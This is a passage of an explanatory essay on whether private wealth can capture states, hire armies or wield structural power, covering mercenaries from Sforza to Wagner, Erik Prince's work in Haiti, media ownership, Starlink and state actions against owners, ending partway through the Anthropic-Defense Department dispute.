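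Competition among billionaires also helps keep any one of them from controlling the state. Ukraine has had several billionaires with their own television channels and friendly legislators, and none has controlled the state for long. Ihor Kolomoisky's channel helped make Volodymyr Zelensky famous and supported his 2019 presidential campaign. In 2023 Zelensky's government jailed Kolomoisky on fraud charges, which he denies.

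Weak courts mattered in both Peru and Moldova, but they are partly a result of state capture, because a ruler who captures a state also weakens its courts. These cases are also few, and they are well known because the men involved were unusually successful or eventually exposed.

Control of a party or an office seems to matter more than the size of the fortune. Montesinos ran much of Peru on about $42 million a year, mostly public money. Shor's network may have had several times that much for the 2024 votes alone, but it didn't control Moldova's police or prosecutors, and his side lost the referendum, the presidency and then the parliamentary election. Plahotniuc controlled both the police and the prosecutors until June 2019. The Constitutional Court ruled for him throughout the week when Moldova had two rival governments, then annulled those rulings the day after his party gave up power.

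## Can private money buy an army?

For several centuries, anyone in Europe with enough money could hire an army. Today private money can buy bodyguards, guards for a mine or a ship, and small teams of former soldiers, but governments pay for almost every large hired force. Private military companies, which sell armed or military services for profit, also depend on governments for weapons, licences and somewhere to operate.

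### When armies were for hire

Italian cities of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries were rich but had few soldiers, so they hired captains, or condottieri, under a contract called a *condotta*. Sean McFate, a former military contractor, writes in *Mercenaries and War* (2019) that kings, wealthy families and popes hired armies too, and that mercenary companies often lived by extortion between jobs. Siena had to buy them off 37 times between 1342 and 1399.

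A captain could also take the city that employed him. When the duke of Milan died in 1447, its citizens declared a republic and hired Francesco Sforza, the duke's son-in-law, to fight Venice. Sforza beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in September 1448 but joined them the next month. He then blockaded Milan until it surrendered, and became its duke in March 1450.

Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, turned a private fortune into an army on a larger scale. In 1625, during the Thirty Years' War, he offered to raise tens of thousands of men for Emperor Ferdinand II, who could not afford them. Wallenstein advanced his own money and what his banker could borrow, then recovered it by making occupied towns pay. Ferdinand came to owe him so much that he gave him the duchy of Mecklenburg. By 1634, Ferdinand suspected Wallenstein of negotiating with the enemy on his own account. Nearly fifty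 of Wallenstein's officers signed a pledge of loyalty to him that January, but in February a group of his own officers killed him for the emperor, who rewarded them from Wallenstein's estates.

The East India Company went furthest in turning private wealth into an army. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax. By 1803 the company had about 260,000 soldiers, mostly Indians under British officers, roughly twice as many as the British army.

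But the company held its powers under a charter that Parliament could change. In 1857 much of the Bengal Army, the largest of its three armies, rebelled. Britain put down the rebellion, and the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territory and soldiers to the Crown. Many of the company's European soldiers protested that they had been transferred without their consent or a new enlistment bonus, and about 10,000 took their discharge. The shareholders lost their army but kept receiving dividends until 1874.

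Private money started Wallenstein's army and the company's, but taxes and plunder sustained them. Even a very rich man could not pay tens of thousands of soldiers himself for long. He needed territory to tax, which put him in competition with rulers.

### Why states ended the trade

States acquired their monopoly on force late. Until about 1900, mercenaries, merchant companies and other private fighters were an accepted part of international life, according to Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of Janice Thomson's history *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994).

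Thomson argues that governments had encouraged private violence because it was cheap and they could deny responsibility for it. In wartime a king could license privateers, which were privately owned warships, without paying for a navy. But privateers often turned to piracy after the war, and trading companies started wars their governments did not want. Governments also began to hold one another responsible for attacks launched from their territory, so each had a reason to stop its own people from fighting privately abroad.

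In 1793, the French envoy Edmond-Charles Genêt recruited Americans to attack British ships and Spanish territory. President Washington wanted to stay out of France's war with Britain and Spain, and the next year Congress made such expeditions a crime. Many other countries later passed similar laws.

McFate puts the turning point much earlier, in 1648. The Thirty Years' War had devastated central Europe, partly because unpaid mercenaries lived off the countryside, and rulers decided to keep standing armies. This explains why rulers wanted permanent armies, but not why they kept hiring foreigners for two more centuries. Britain rented German regiments to fight the American colonists, and McFate himself dates the last mercenary army in a state's service to the Crimean War, in 1854. Thomson's explanation fits the late date better. Conscription probably helped too, since a state that could draft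 its own citizens had less need to hire foreigners.

### Who buys force today?

In *Corporate Warriors* (2003), Peter Singer sorted the new private military firms by how close they come to the fighting. Some fight or command troops, others train and advise them, and others supply food, transport and repairs. Few contractors in America's recent wars carried weapons. McFate reports that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Afghanistan, had nearly 50,000 contractors in 2018, of whom only 2,002 were armed.

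Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the market. McFate writes that the Pentagon spent about $160 billion on private security contractors from 2007 to 2012, but that sum seems to include all contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, including cooks and truck drivers. Estimates of the worldwide security industry run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but most of that pays for guards at places like shops and offices.

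McFate calls multinational corporations the biggest new clients of mercenaries. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan hired an American firm to protect its mine in Papua, Indonesia, and China's state oil company hired guards in South Sudan. Shipping lines pay armed teams to travel on ships through waters where pirates operate. These companies want to protect a site or a cargo, usually with the host government's permission, whereas clients who want to fight a war are nearly always states. The United Arab Emirates, for example, hired 1,800 Latin American soldiers to fight in Yemen, at two to four times their old salaries.

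Private clients buy little military force, and cost alone does not explain why. According to the Congressional Budget Office, which McFate cites, an American infantry battalion at war cost $110 million a year, and a comparable private unit cost $99 million. At that price, a 4 percent return on Elon Musk's $890 billion would pay for about 360 private units indefinitely.

However, $99 million buys armed men who work under a state's protection. The American government gave its contractors bases, air support and, in Iraq, immunity from local courts for several years. A private buyer would have to find a country willing to host the force. Manufacturers also need their governments' permission to sell fighter jets and air defences, and governments rarely let a private person buy them.

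A battle in Syria in February 2018 illustrates how vulnerable such a force is without air cover. About 500 fighters, including men from the Russian company Wagner, attacked a gas plant where some 30 American special forces soldiers were stationed. The attackers had tanks and artillery but no air cover, because Russia's air force stayed out of the fight. McFate emphasises that America's best soldiers and aircraft needed four hours to drive them off, but the attackers killed no Americans, while American aircraft killed at least dozens of them.

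Billionaires have sometimes used armed men in their own countries. Ihor Kolomoisky helped pay for volunteer battalions to fight Russian-backed separatists in 2014, when he was governor of a Ukrainian region. In March 2015 armed men occupied the headquarters of UkrTransNafta, a state pipeline company, to protect his financial interests. President Petro Poroshenko removed him as governor within a week. The battalions, which formally belonged to the interior ministry, did not fight to keep him in office.

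### Erik Prince in Haiti

In 2025, Haiti's government hired Erik Prince, one of the best-known private military contractors. His new company, Vectus Global, is helping to fight the gangs that control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Prince also founded Blackwater, the American firm whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007.

The terms of Prince's deal with Haiti are unclear. Prince said he had a ten-year deal and that his company would later help Haiti tax imports from the Dominican Republic, but he would not tell Reuters what Haiti was paying, according to *Trump ally Erik Prince plans to keep personnel in Haiti* (Reuters, 2025). *Blackwater founder to deploy nearly 200 personnel to Haiti* (Michigan Public, 2025) cites a person who knew the plans and described a one-year deal for nearly 200 personnel. Haiti used to collect half its tax revenue at the Dominican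 border, so a share of those taxes could be worth far more than a fee for fighting. Prince has made a similar arrangement with the Democratic Republic of Congo to help secure and tax its minerals.

The force is small compared with its enemy. The main gang coalition may have between 12,000 and 20,000 members, about 3,000 of them heavily armed (Shell, 2026, *Securing America's Near Abroad*). Vectus partly compensates with drones. The task force it works with had carried out more than 2,000 drone strikes by October 2026 (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026, *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*). Human Rights Watch documented 141 strikes between March 2025 and January 2026, which killed at least 1,243 people (JURIST, *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*). The dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children (The Express Tribune, 2026), though the true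 number of civilians may be much higher.

Prince had measured success by whether people could drive from Port-au-Prince to the northern city of Cap-Haïtien without gangs stopping them. He expected to control the main roads within about a year. Eighteen months later, Paton Walsh and Hu found gang checkpoints still blocking the route. But the United Nations said in September 2026 that security operations had helped stop the gangs from expanding in the capital and had cleared some areas.

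Gangs had left several central neighbourhoods by December, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). Their departure cannot be credited to Vectus alone, because a UN-backed force and Salvadoran soldiers were also there by then. Drones can kill gang members but cannot patrol the streets afterwards, and a clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that there are too few police and soldiers to hold the areas they have retaken.

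In *The Market for Force* (2005), Deborah Avant argued that hiring private force changes who controls that force, and that weak states are more likely than strong ones to lose control. Haiti is an extreme case of a weak state, because its government had already lost control of most of Port-au-Prince when it hired Erik Prince. If Prince's company, Vectus, gains a lasting role in collecting customs duties, the government will depend on it for revenue as well as security.

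### Hired forces against governments

Executive Outcomes, a South African firm founded by a former special forces officer, shows how much a small force can achieve when it works for a government. In Angola it recaptured an oil town and helped push the UNITA rebels towards a peace agreement. In Sierra Leone it drove rebels away from the capital and out of the main diamond fields within months. McFate puts its fee there at $1.2 million a month, and the firm also gained a share of the mines' profits.

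The company's successes did not last long after its contracts ended. It left Sierra Leone in January 1997, as a peace deal required, and soldiers overthrew the government four months later. War returned to Angola in 1998. The table compares the company with private plots against governments and with Wagner's mutiny. Most of the sizes are approximate.

| Force | Size | Who paid | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
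| Executive Outcomes, Angola, 1993–96 | 500 | Angola's government | Defeat UNITA | Peace deal in 1994; war resumed in 1998 |
| Executive Outcomes, Sierra Leone, 1995–97 | 200 | Sierra Leone's government | Defeat rebels | Peace deal in 1996; coup in 1997 |
| Equatorial Guinea plot, 2004 | 85 | Private investors | Install an exiled politician | Police arrested the men before they could attack |
| Landing in Venezuela, 2020 | 60 | Little money ever arrived | Capture President Nicolás Maduro | Security forces killed or captured most of them |
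| Killing of Haiti's president, 2021 | Two dozen | Businessmen in Florida, according to US prosecutors | Replace the president | President died; plotters gained no office |
| Wagner mutiny, Russia, 2023 | 8,000 to 25,000 | The Russian state | Remove the military's leaders | Ended in a day; Wagner's leader died two months later |

Simon Mann, a former British officer who had worked with Executive Outcomes, led the plot in Equatorial Guinea, which had recently become rich from oil. Police in Zimbabwe arrested Mann and about 70 others when their plane stopped in Harare to collect weapons. McFate reports that one recruit had told the South African, British and American authorities about the plan. Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, later pleaded guilty in South Africa to helping finance it.

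A larger force is harder to keep secret. Suppose each recruit has a 2 percent chance of giving the plan away, independently of the others. With 70 recruits, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^70, or 76 percent. With 300, it is more than 99 percent. A government can assemble soldiers in the open, but a private buyer has to do it secretly, and a force large enough to hold a country is too large to hide.

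Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier, signed a contract with representatives of the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó for an operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, priced at about $213 million. The representatives backed out after paying $50,000 in expenses. Goudreau's partners went ahead with a landing by boat with about 60 men, although Colombian police had seized some of their weapons and the Associated Press had described the plan two days earlier. The landing failed. The United States captured Maduro in January 2026, using its own special forces and more than 150 aircraft.

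The men who attacked the home of President Jovenel Moïse in Haiti were mostly retired Colombian soldiers. A security company in Florida had recruited them, and US prosecutors say its owners expected contracts from the next government. The attackers met so little resistance that investigators suspected some of the president's guards of helping them. But once Moïse was dead, nobody who could protect the attackers did so. Police killed three of the Colombians and caught most of the others within days, and American courts have since sentenced several of the plotters to life in prison.

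A few armed men can evidently kill a president. But their employer can't govern afterwards unless police officers, ministers and tax collectors accept his orders, and none of the plotters had arranged that.

### Who paid for Wagner?

Wagner looked like the exception. It was a private army with tanks, aircraft and, at its peak, perhaps 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, many of whom it had recruited from prisons. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had grown rich in catering.

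On 27 June 2023, three days after Wagner's mutiny ended, President Vladimir Putin said that the state had fully funded the group. The Russian government had denied any connection with Wagner for years, according to the Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023). Putin said that in the year to May 2023 the state spent 70.4 billion rubles on pay and 15.9 billion on bonuses, together about $1 billion, and another 110 billion on insurance (Interfax, *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*). Prigozhin's company Concord also earned 80 billion rubles that year from supplying food to the military, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

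Putin had just survived a mutiny and had reason to portray Wagner as entirely dependent on the state. He also left out Wagner's income abroad. McFate reports that Evro Polis, a Russian company, used Wagner to capture Syrian oil fields in return for a stake in the oil. Wagner also had mining interests in Africa. For the war in Ukraine, though, other evidence supports Putin's account. Prigozhin spent the spring of 2023 publicly demanding shells from the Defence Ministry. After the mutiny, Russian media reported that Wagner was handing its heavy weapons to the army. MEMRI, an American group that translates foreign media, concluded from this that the state had also equipped Wagner.

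Prigozhin could not have funded the army himself for long. If a fifth of Concord's 80 billion rubles was profit, that 16 billion would have covered Wagner's pay and bonuses for about ten weeks.

The quarrel that led to the mutiny was partly about who employed the soldiers. In June 2023 the Defence Ministry told all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that Prigozhin refused. He also said the state should look after Wagner's veterans, because he might be gone tomorrow.

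On 24 June Prigozhin's men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. They shot down several aircraft and killed at least ten airmen. Few soldiers tried to stop them on the ground, but no army unit joined them. That evening Prigozhin turned the column round after Belarus's president brokered a deal for him to go into exile and his men to escape prosecution.

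Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, along with Wagner's military commander. Many Western officials believe that the Russian government killed him, which it denies. Some of his fighters moved to Belarus, others signed with the Defence Ministry, and the ministry's new Africa Corps took over much of Wagner's work in Africa. The mutiny frightened one of the strongest governments in the world, but that government kept control of the army's pay, weapons and most of its men.

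### Why would the soldiers obey?

A principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting a hired person to act in the employer's interest when the two have different interests. Every employer has this problem, but an employer of soldiers cannot safely dismiss those who disobey, and often cannot sue them.

A government's contract with a military company may be enforceable. In 1997 Papua New Guinea hired the British-based firm Sandline for $36 million to fight separatists and paid half in advance. Its own army objected and expelled the mercenaries, and the prime minister stepped aside. An arbitration tribunal still ordered the country to pay the other $18 million. But no court would order someone to pay for a coup, or order mercenaries to carry one out. McFate writes that some employers deal with this by making their soldiers business partners, as with Executive Outcomes, which had an interest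 in Sierra Leone's mines. This gives the soldiers a reason to protect the business, but they may also wonder whether they need the employer.

Niccolò Machiavelli, who helped organise Florence's defences before he wrote *The Prince*, thought hired captains were dangerous because an incompetent one loses the war, while an able one seeks greatness for himself and may attack his employer to get it. Sforza was one of his examples. McFate replies that Machiavelli was simply a bad customer. Ten of Florence's mercenary captains defected in 1505, but the citizen militia Machiavelli raised to replace such men lost badly to professional soldiers in 1512. McFate's example of a loyal mercenary is John Hawkwood, an Englishman who served Florence until his death in 1394.

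Florence gave Hawkwood a pension for life, and later citizenship, so he had more to lose by betraying the city than a captain whose pay would stop when the war ended. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) analyses a similar choice for governments that need an army but fear a coup. According to the summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie, 2014), a ruler pays soldiers enough to keep them loyal if he can credibly promise good pay in future, and otherwise keeps the army small.

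A simplified example shows why the promise matters. Suppose a force could seize wealth worth R from its employer, with a probability p of succeeding. The employer pays it w a year, and the soldiers value a dollar next year at δ dollars today. If they expect the pay to continue for as long as they stay loyal, they will do so when

w / (1 − δ) ≥ pR

If R is $10 billion, p is 50 percent and δ is 0.9, the employer has to pay at least $500 million a year. If the soldiers trust only this year's pay, because the job ends with victory, the employer has to pay $5 billion at once. If the force is so weak that p is 2 percent, $200 million at once is enough, but such a force may be too weak to do what the employer wants. Punishment for a failed mutiny, which this example ignores, would lower all these figures.

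Someone who hires an army for a coup is in an especially bad position, because the soldiers know he will need them less after they win and so have reason to doubt his promises. If they are strong enough to put him in power, they may also be strong enough to remove him and collect the taxes themselves. The people behind the plot in Equatorial Guinea seem to have understood this. Adam Roberts, in *The Wonga Coup* (2006), quotes a planning document that told them to expect disloyalty, greed and back-stabbing from one another.

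States face the same danger. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, an NBER summary of work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, argues that a ruling elite that builds a strong army to repress the public has to pay the soldiers extra or make other concessions to prevent a coup. But states can secure loyalty in ways that private employers mostly can't. Their soldiers can expect promotions and pensions from an institution that will probably outlive any commander, and many care about their country or regiment. McFate points out that a soldier who refuses to deploy faces a court martial, while a contractor can turn down the job.

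Many rulers also divide their forces so that no single commander can act alone. The Saudi monarchy, for example, has long kept a national guard separate from the army. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a ruler who knows how serious an outside threat is can always keep the army loyal with some combination of rewards and limits on its ability to fight him. This result depends on the ruler judging the threat correctly, which rulers often fail to do. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023.

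A private employer could copy some of these methods by hiring several rival companies, or foreigners with no local following. Byzantine emperors used Norse bodyguards partly for this reason. But dividing a force makes it less useful against an outside enemy.

Preventing a coup also does not guarantee that soldiers will fight. Amegashie treats these as separate problems, since pay high enough to stop an army from removing its ruler may not be enough to make it shoot at crowds. In 2011 Egypt's generals probably would not have overthrown Hosni Mubarak on their own, but they refused to use force to save him when millions of people demanded that he go.

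### What the law forbids

International law does little to stop mercenaries. Article 47 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions denies them the right to be treated as prisoners of war, but a person must meet six conditions to count as a mercenary. These include fighting mainly for private gain, earning much more than the army's own soldiers, and being neither a citizen nor a resident of a country in the war. The historian Geoffrey Best mocked the definition as too easy to escape. A client can avoid the rule by enlisting hired fighters in its own army.

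African states pushed for the ban because mercenaries had fought against newly independent governments. Fotherby (2009), in a New Zealand law journal, argues that deference to powerful states left the ban with fatal weaknesses. The UN's 1989 convention against mercenaries makes it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train them, and covers plots to overthrow a government in peacetime. Fewer than 40 states have joined, and none is a permanent member of the Security Council.

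The non-binding Montreux Document of 2008, which about 60 states support, restates the legal duties of states that hire, host or license private military companies, rather than banning the companies. It also lists good practices, such as checking employees' records. Some companies have adopted voluntary standards, but McFate reports that many in the industry regard these as marketing, and that large clients do not seem to favour certified firms.

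National laws have more effect, because a government can use them against people and companies on its own territory. Americans need a State Department licence to provide military services abroad. The White House said in August 2025 that it neither funded nor oversaw Prince's work in Haiti, but the State Department later confirmed that it had licensed his company, so it could have stopped him by refusing. In 2010 Blackwater, by then renamed, agreed to pay $42 million over violations of export rules. American prosecutors charged Goudreau in 2024 with illegally exporting weapons for the Venezuelan landing.

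The US Neutrality Act, which descends from a 1794 law, forbids anyone in the US to launch or finance a military expedition against a country with which the US is at peace. Prosecutors used it against some of the people who plotted to remove Moïse. They also used it against Cherno Njie, a Texas property developer who financed an attempt to overthrow Gambia's president in December 2014. Njie planned to become the country's interim leader and budgeted about $221,000. He expected Gambian soldiers to join the roughly ten men who attacked the presidential residence, but the guards opened fire. A US court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

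A 1998 South African law required citizens to get government approval before giving military help abroad. Executive Outcomes closed at the end of that year, though it was already losing work. Thatcher later pleaded guilty to breaking the same law. But laws like these only work if governments are willing to enforce them. Russia's criminal code also bans mercenaries, yet Wagner operated for nine years while the state paid it.

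All 50 US states have laws or constitutional provisions against private armies. Illinois fined Herman Presser $10 for leading about 400 armed members of a workers' militia through Chicago in 1879 without the governor's permission, and the Supreme Court upheld the state's law in 1886. States rarely prosecute people under these laws, but after the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, the city used Virginia's laws to win court orders that barred several groups from returning as armed units.

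American companies may still hire licensed guards, but they hired guards on a much larger scale in the nineteenth century. In July 1892 Carnegie Steel sent 300 men from the Pinkerton detective agency to take back its mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, from strikers. The strikers fought them for a day and forced them to surrender. Pennsylvania's governor then sent about 8,500 state militiamen, who took control of the town without a battle, and the company reopened the mill.

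## Does ownership give power that spending does not, and can a state take it back?

Owners can influence a government without paying for an election, an official or a soldier. Governments need companies to invest, hire people and supply essentials such as fuel and communications, so they have reason to avoid upsetting the owners. This influence, which comes from owning what others depend on, is called structural power.

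### Why governments court investors

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in politics. Executives decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to employ. Officials can forbid some of these decisions, but they cannot order a company to open a factory, so they offer incentives such as low taxes or quick permits. Voters also tend to punish a government when jobs disappear. An executive who cancels a factory after a tax rise can therefore make the next finance minister wary of raising taxes, even if the executive had no political aim.

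Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's factory in Brandenburg, a German state with a social democratic government. The state let Tesla clear forest and start building on provisional permits before it gave the factory final approval. In February 2024, most residents who took part in a local vote opposed Tesla's later plan to expand the factory. The council approved a smaller expansion three months later.

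Marxists and free-market economists have both claimed that this dependence forces every government under capitalism to protect the essential interests of owners. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the claim with a mathematical model and found it false for policies already in place. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment.

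One way to do this is to tax the profits that owners take out of a business but not those they reinvest. Suppose a company can invest $100 this year and get $110 back next year. The government taxes its profits at 30 percent but lets it deduct the whole investment. The deduction saves $30 in tax, so the investment really costs $70. The company keeps $77 of the $110, which is still 10 percent more than it put in. In general, each dollar it gives up returns

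(1 + r)(1 − t₁) / (1 − t₀)

where r is the return before tax, t₀ is the tax rate when the company invests, and t₁ is the rate when the money comes back. If the two rates are equal they cancel out, however high they are.

The result changes if the company expects a tax that has not started yet. With t₀ at zero and t₁ at 30 percent, the company pays the full $100 and gets back only $77, so its owners are better off taking the money now. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore found that governments do depend on investors while people expect a redistributive policy that has not yet been carried out.

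France in 1981 fits this second result. Money began leaving the country around the time François Mitterrand won the presidency, before most of his programme of nationalisation and higher spending had become law. His government devalued the franc three times and largely changed course in 1983. Capital flight was only part of the reason, because high inflation and a trade deficit would have caused trouble anyway.

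The model weakens Lindblom's claim for a government that can stay in office and keep its promises, but less so in a country where investors expect the next election to change the tax rate again. A company choosing between two countries for one very profitable factory will also prefer the country with lower taxes, even if both let it deduct the whole cost.

A single rich person can rarely direct this kind of power. In September 2022 Liz Truss, Britain's new prime minister, announced large tax cuts, including abolishing the top rate of income tax, without saying how she would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds so quickly that the Bank of England had to intervene, and Truss dropped most of the cuts and resigned within a month. The investors had not planned this together, and many would have paid less tax under her plan.

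### Owning the news

The owner of a news channel has more personal control than a donor who buys advertisements. The donor has to pay for each thirty-second advertisement, while the owner can influence the coverage all day and may make a profit from it.

Rupert Murdoch's company launched Fox News in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared about 9,000 towns, some of which had the channel by the 2000 election. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in similar towns without it. A half-point gain in vote share widens a candidate's lead by a full point, which is twice what Spenkuch and Toniatti found when one side's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation.

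DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated the share of viewers Fox persuaded to vote Republican. Suppose the channel's arrival led 10 percent of a town's voters to watch, and half of them would not otherwise have voted Republican. If the Republican share then rose by half a point, Fox persuaded one in ten of that half. The actual estimates range from 3 to 28 percent, mostly because audience figures vary widely between surveys.

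Towns with Fox might still have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, in *Bias in Cable News* (2017), therefore compared places where Fox had different channel numbers. People who flick through channels from the bottom watch more of the low-numbered ones, and cable companies had mostly assigned the numbers for reasons unrelated to local politics. An extra two and a half minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points.

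They then used a model to estimate that, without Fox, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 estimate is much less certain, because it requires guessing what Fox's viewers would have watched and believed after twelve years without it. Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated that Fox was further to the right than the position that would have attracted the most viewers. If so, its owner may have accepted a smaller audience in exchange for influence.

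Viewers limit what an owner can do. In January 2021 Murdoch wrote in an email, "We want to make Trump a non person". But many of Fox's viewers remained loyal to Trump, and its commentators supported him again in 2024.

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, for $44 billion in 2022, about 100 times what he gave to Republican causes for the 2026 elections. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed made people who had been using the chronological one 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.

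Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. While it was on, it had shown people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional media, and they had started following conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This may explain why earlier experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook, found little change from turning the algorithm off, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

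The effects were small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, but they appeared after only seven weeks, as Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, pointed out in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with, and they did not measure votes. The experiment also cannot show how much of the slant Musk chose, because the researchers did not compare X with Twitter before he bought it, and an algorithm that promotes whatever makes people respond could favour conservative activists without anyone intending it.

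### Who can switch off Starlink?

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, since the Russian invasion of 2022. That September, Ukraine asked Musk to turn on coverage near Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused, and later said he had not wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson at first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected himself.

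A second decision that month is still in dispute. Three people told Reuters that Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Engineers switched off at least 100 terminals, which disrupted drones, artillery and a plan to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, according to Brovko in *Reuters*. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, a private citizen changed the course of a battle with one instruction, though Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson in November.

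The US Defense Department began paying for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, and Ukrainian forces also use Starshield, SpaceX's military version. This gave the American government more say over the service but gave Ukraine no control. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian officials said that Starshield terminals were losing their connection at high speed, which hampered attack drones and air defence. According to The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026), Musk wrote that any limits on speed or usage "are decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS" (the president).

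*Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk ordered the slowdown himself. Other outlets said the White House was involved, which Trump denied. On 24 October Musk instead said that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using Starlink for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". It therefore remains unclear whether the slowdown was an exercise of private power or of state power through a private company.

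Governments have responded by looking for other suppliers, but there are few good ones. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites, while its nearest rival, the French company Eutelsat, has just over 600 in its OneWeb network. Christian von der Ropp, a satellite consultant, told Reuters that OneWeb's terminals are too bulky and use too much power for the front line, and that Ukraine would have to replace thousands of terminals to switch. The European Union's planned constellation, IRIS², is years away. Ukraine has signed an agreement with the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia to explore building its own system, with the first satellites due in 2028. According to *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), Canada has awarded a C$2.3 billion contract for a domestic network.

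Musk may therefore keep his power over Ukraine's communications for years, but using it weakens it, because customers who have lost a connection have more reason to pay for a second network.

### Five owners against governments

Lindblom also recognised that owners depend on the state. According to The New York Review of Books, one of his rules was that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. The table compares five owners who lost that protection or nearly lost it.

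| Owner | Assets | What the state used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Russia, 2003 | Control of the oil company Yukos; about $15 billion | Arrest, tax claims and a forced auction | Ten years in prison, then exile; a state company took most of Yukos |
| Princes and businessmen, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Companies, land and foreign shares | Detention in a hotel without trial | Settlements worth more than $100 billion, according to the government |
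| Jack Ma, China, 2020 | Control of the payments company Ant, worth over $300 billion | A blocked share sale, fines and restructuring | Ma lost control of Ant but stayed free and rich |
| Elon Musk, United States, 2025 | SpaceX, Tesla and X | Threats to cancel contracts | The two sides made peace within months |
| Anthropic, United States, 2026 | AI models that defence agencies used | A ban on federal use and a blacklisting | Courts disagreed; the case continues |

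Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia, and his company Yukos pumped about a fifth of the country's oil. He funded opposition parties, challenged President Putin over corruption at a televised meeting, and was discussing the sale of a large stake to an American oil company. Armed agents arrested him on his plane in October 2003. The government then claimed more than $20 billion in unpaid taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main production business. An unknown company bought it for $9.35 billion and passed it to Rosneft, a state oil company, within days.

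In November 2017 Saudi officials called in hundreds of people in what they described as an anti-corruption campaign, and held many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. One detainee, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, had a fortune of about $19 billion, including shares in companies such as Citigroup and Twitter. He left after almost three months with a settlement whose terms he has never disclosed. Officials said the settlements totaled $100 billion, much of it in property and shares rather than cash, but nobody outside the government has been able to check that total.

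Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Less than two weeks later, the authorities stopped his company Ant's $34 billion share sale, two days before trading was due to start. They later made Ant reorganise under stricter financial rules, and Ma's voting rights fell from more than half to about 6 percent. In 2023 Ant valued itself at about a quarter of its 2020 price. The authorities had real reasons to regulate a company that arranged huge numbers of loans with mostly other people's money, but the timing suggests that the speech mattered too.

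When Musk broke with Trump in June 2025, each threatened something the other needed. After Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, Musk said SpaceX would retire the capsule that carried American astronauts to the space station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value in a day. The Wall Street Journal reported that July that officials had since reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the government could not do without most of them.

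The Anthropic dispute began over contract terms. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted permission to use the company's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) observes that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while declaring it a supply chain risk would have treated it as a danger to national security.

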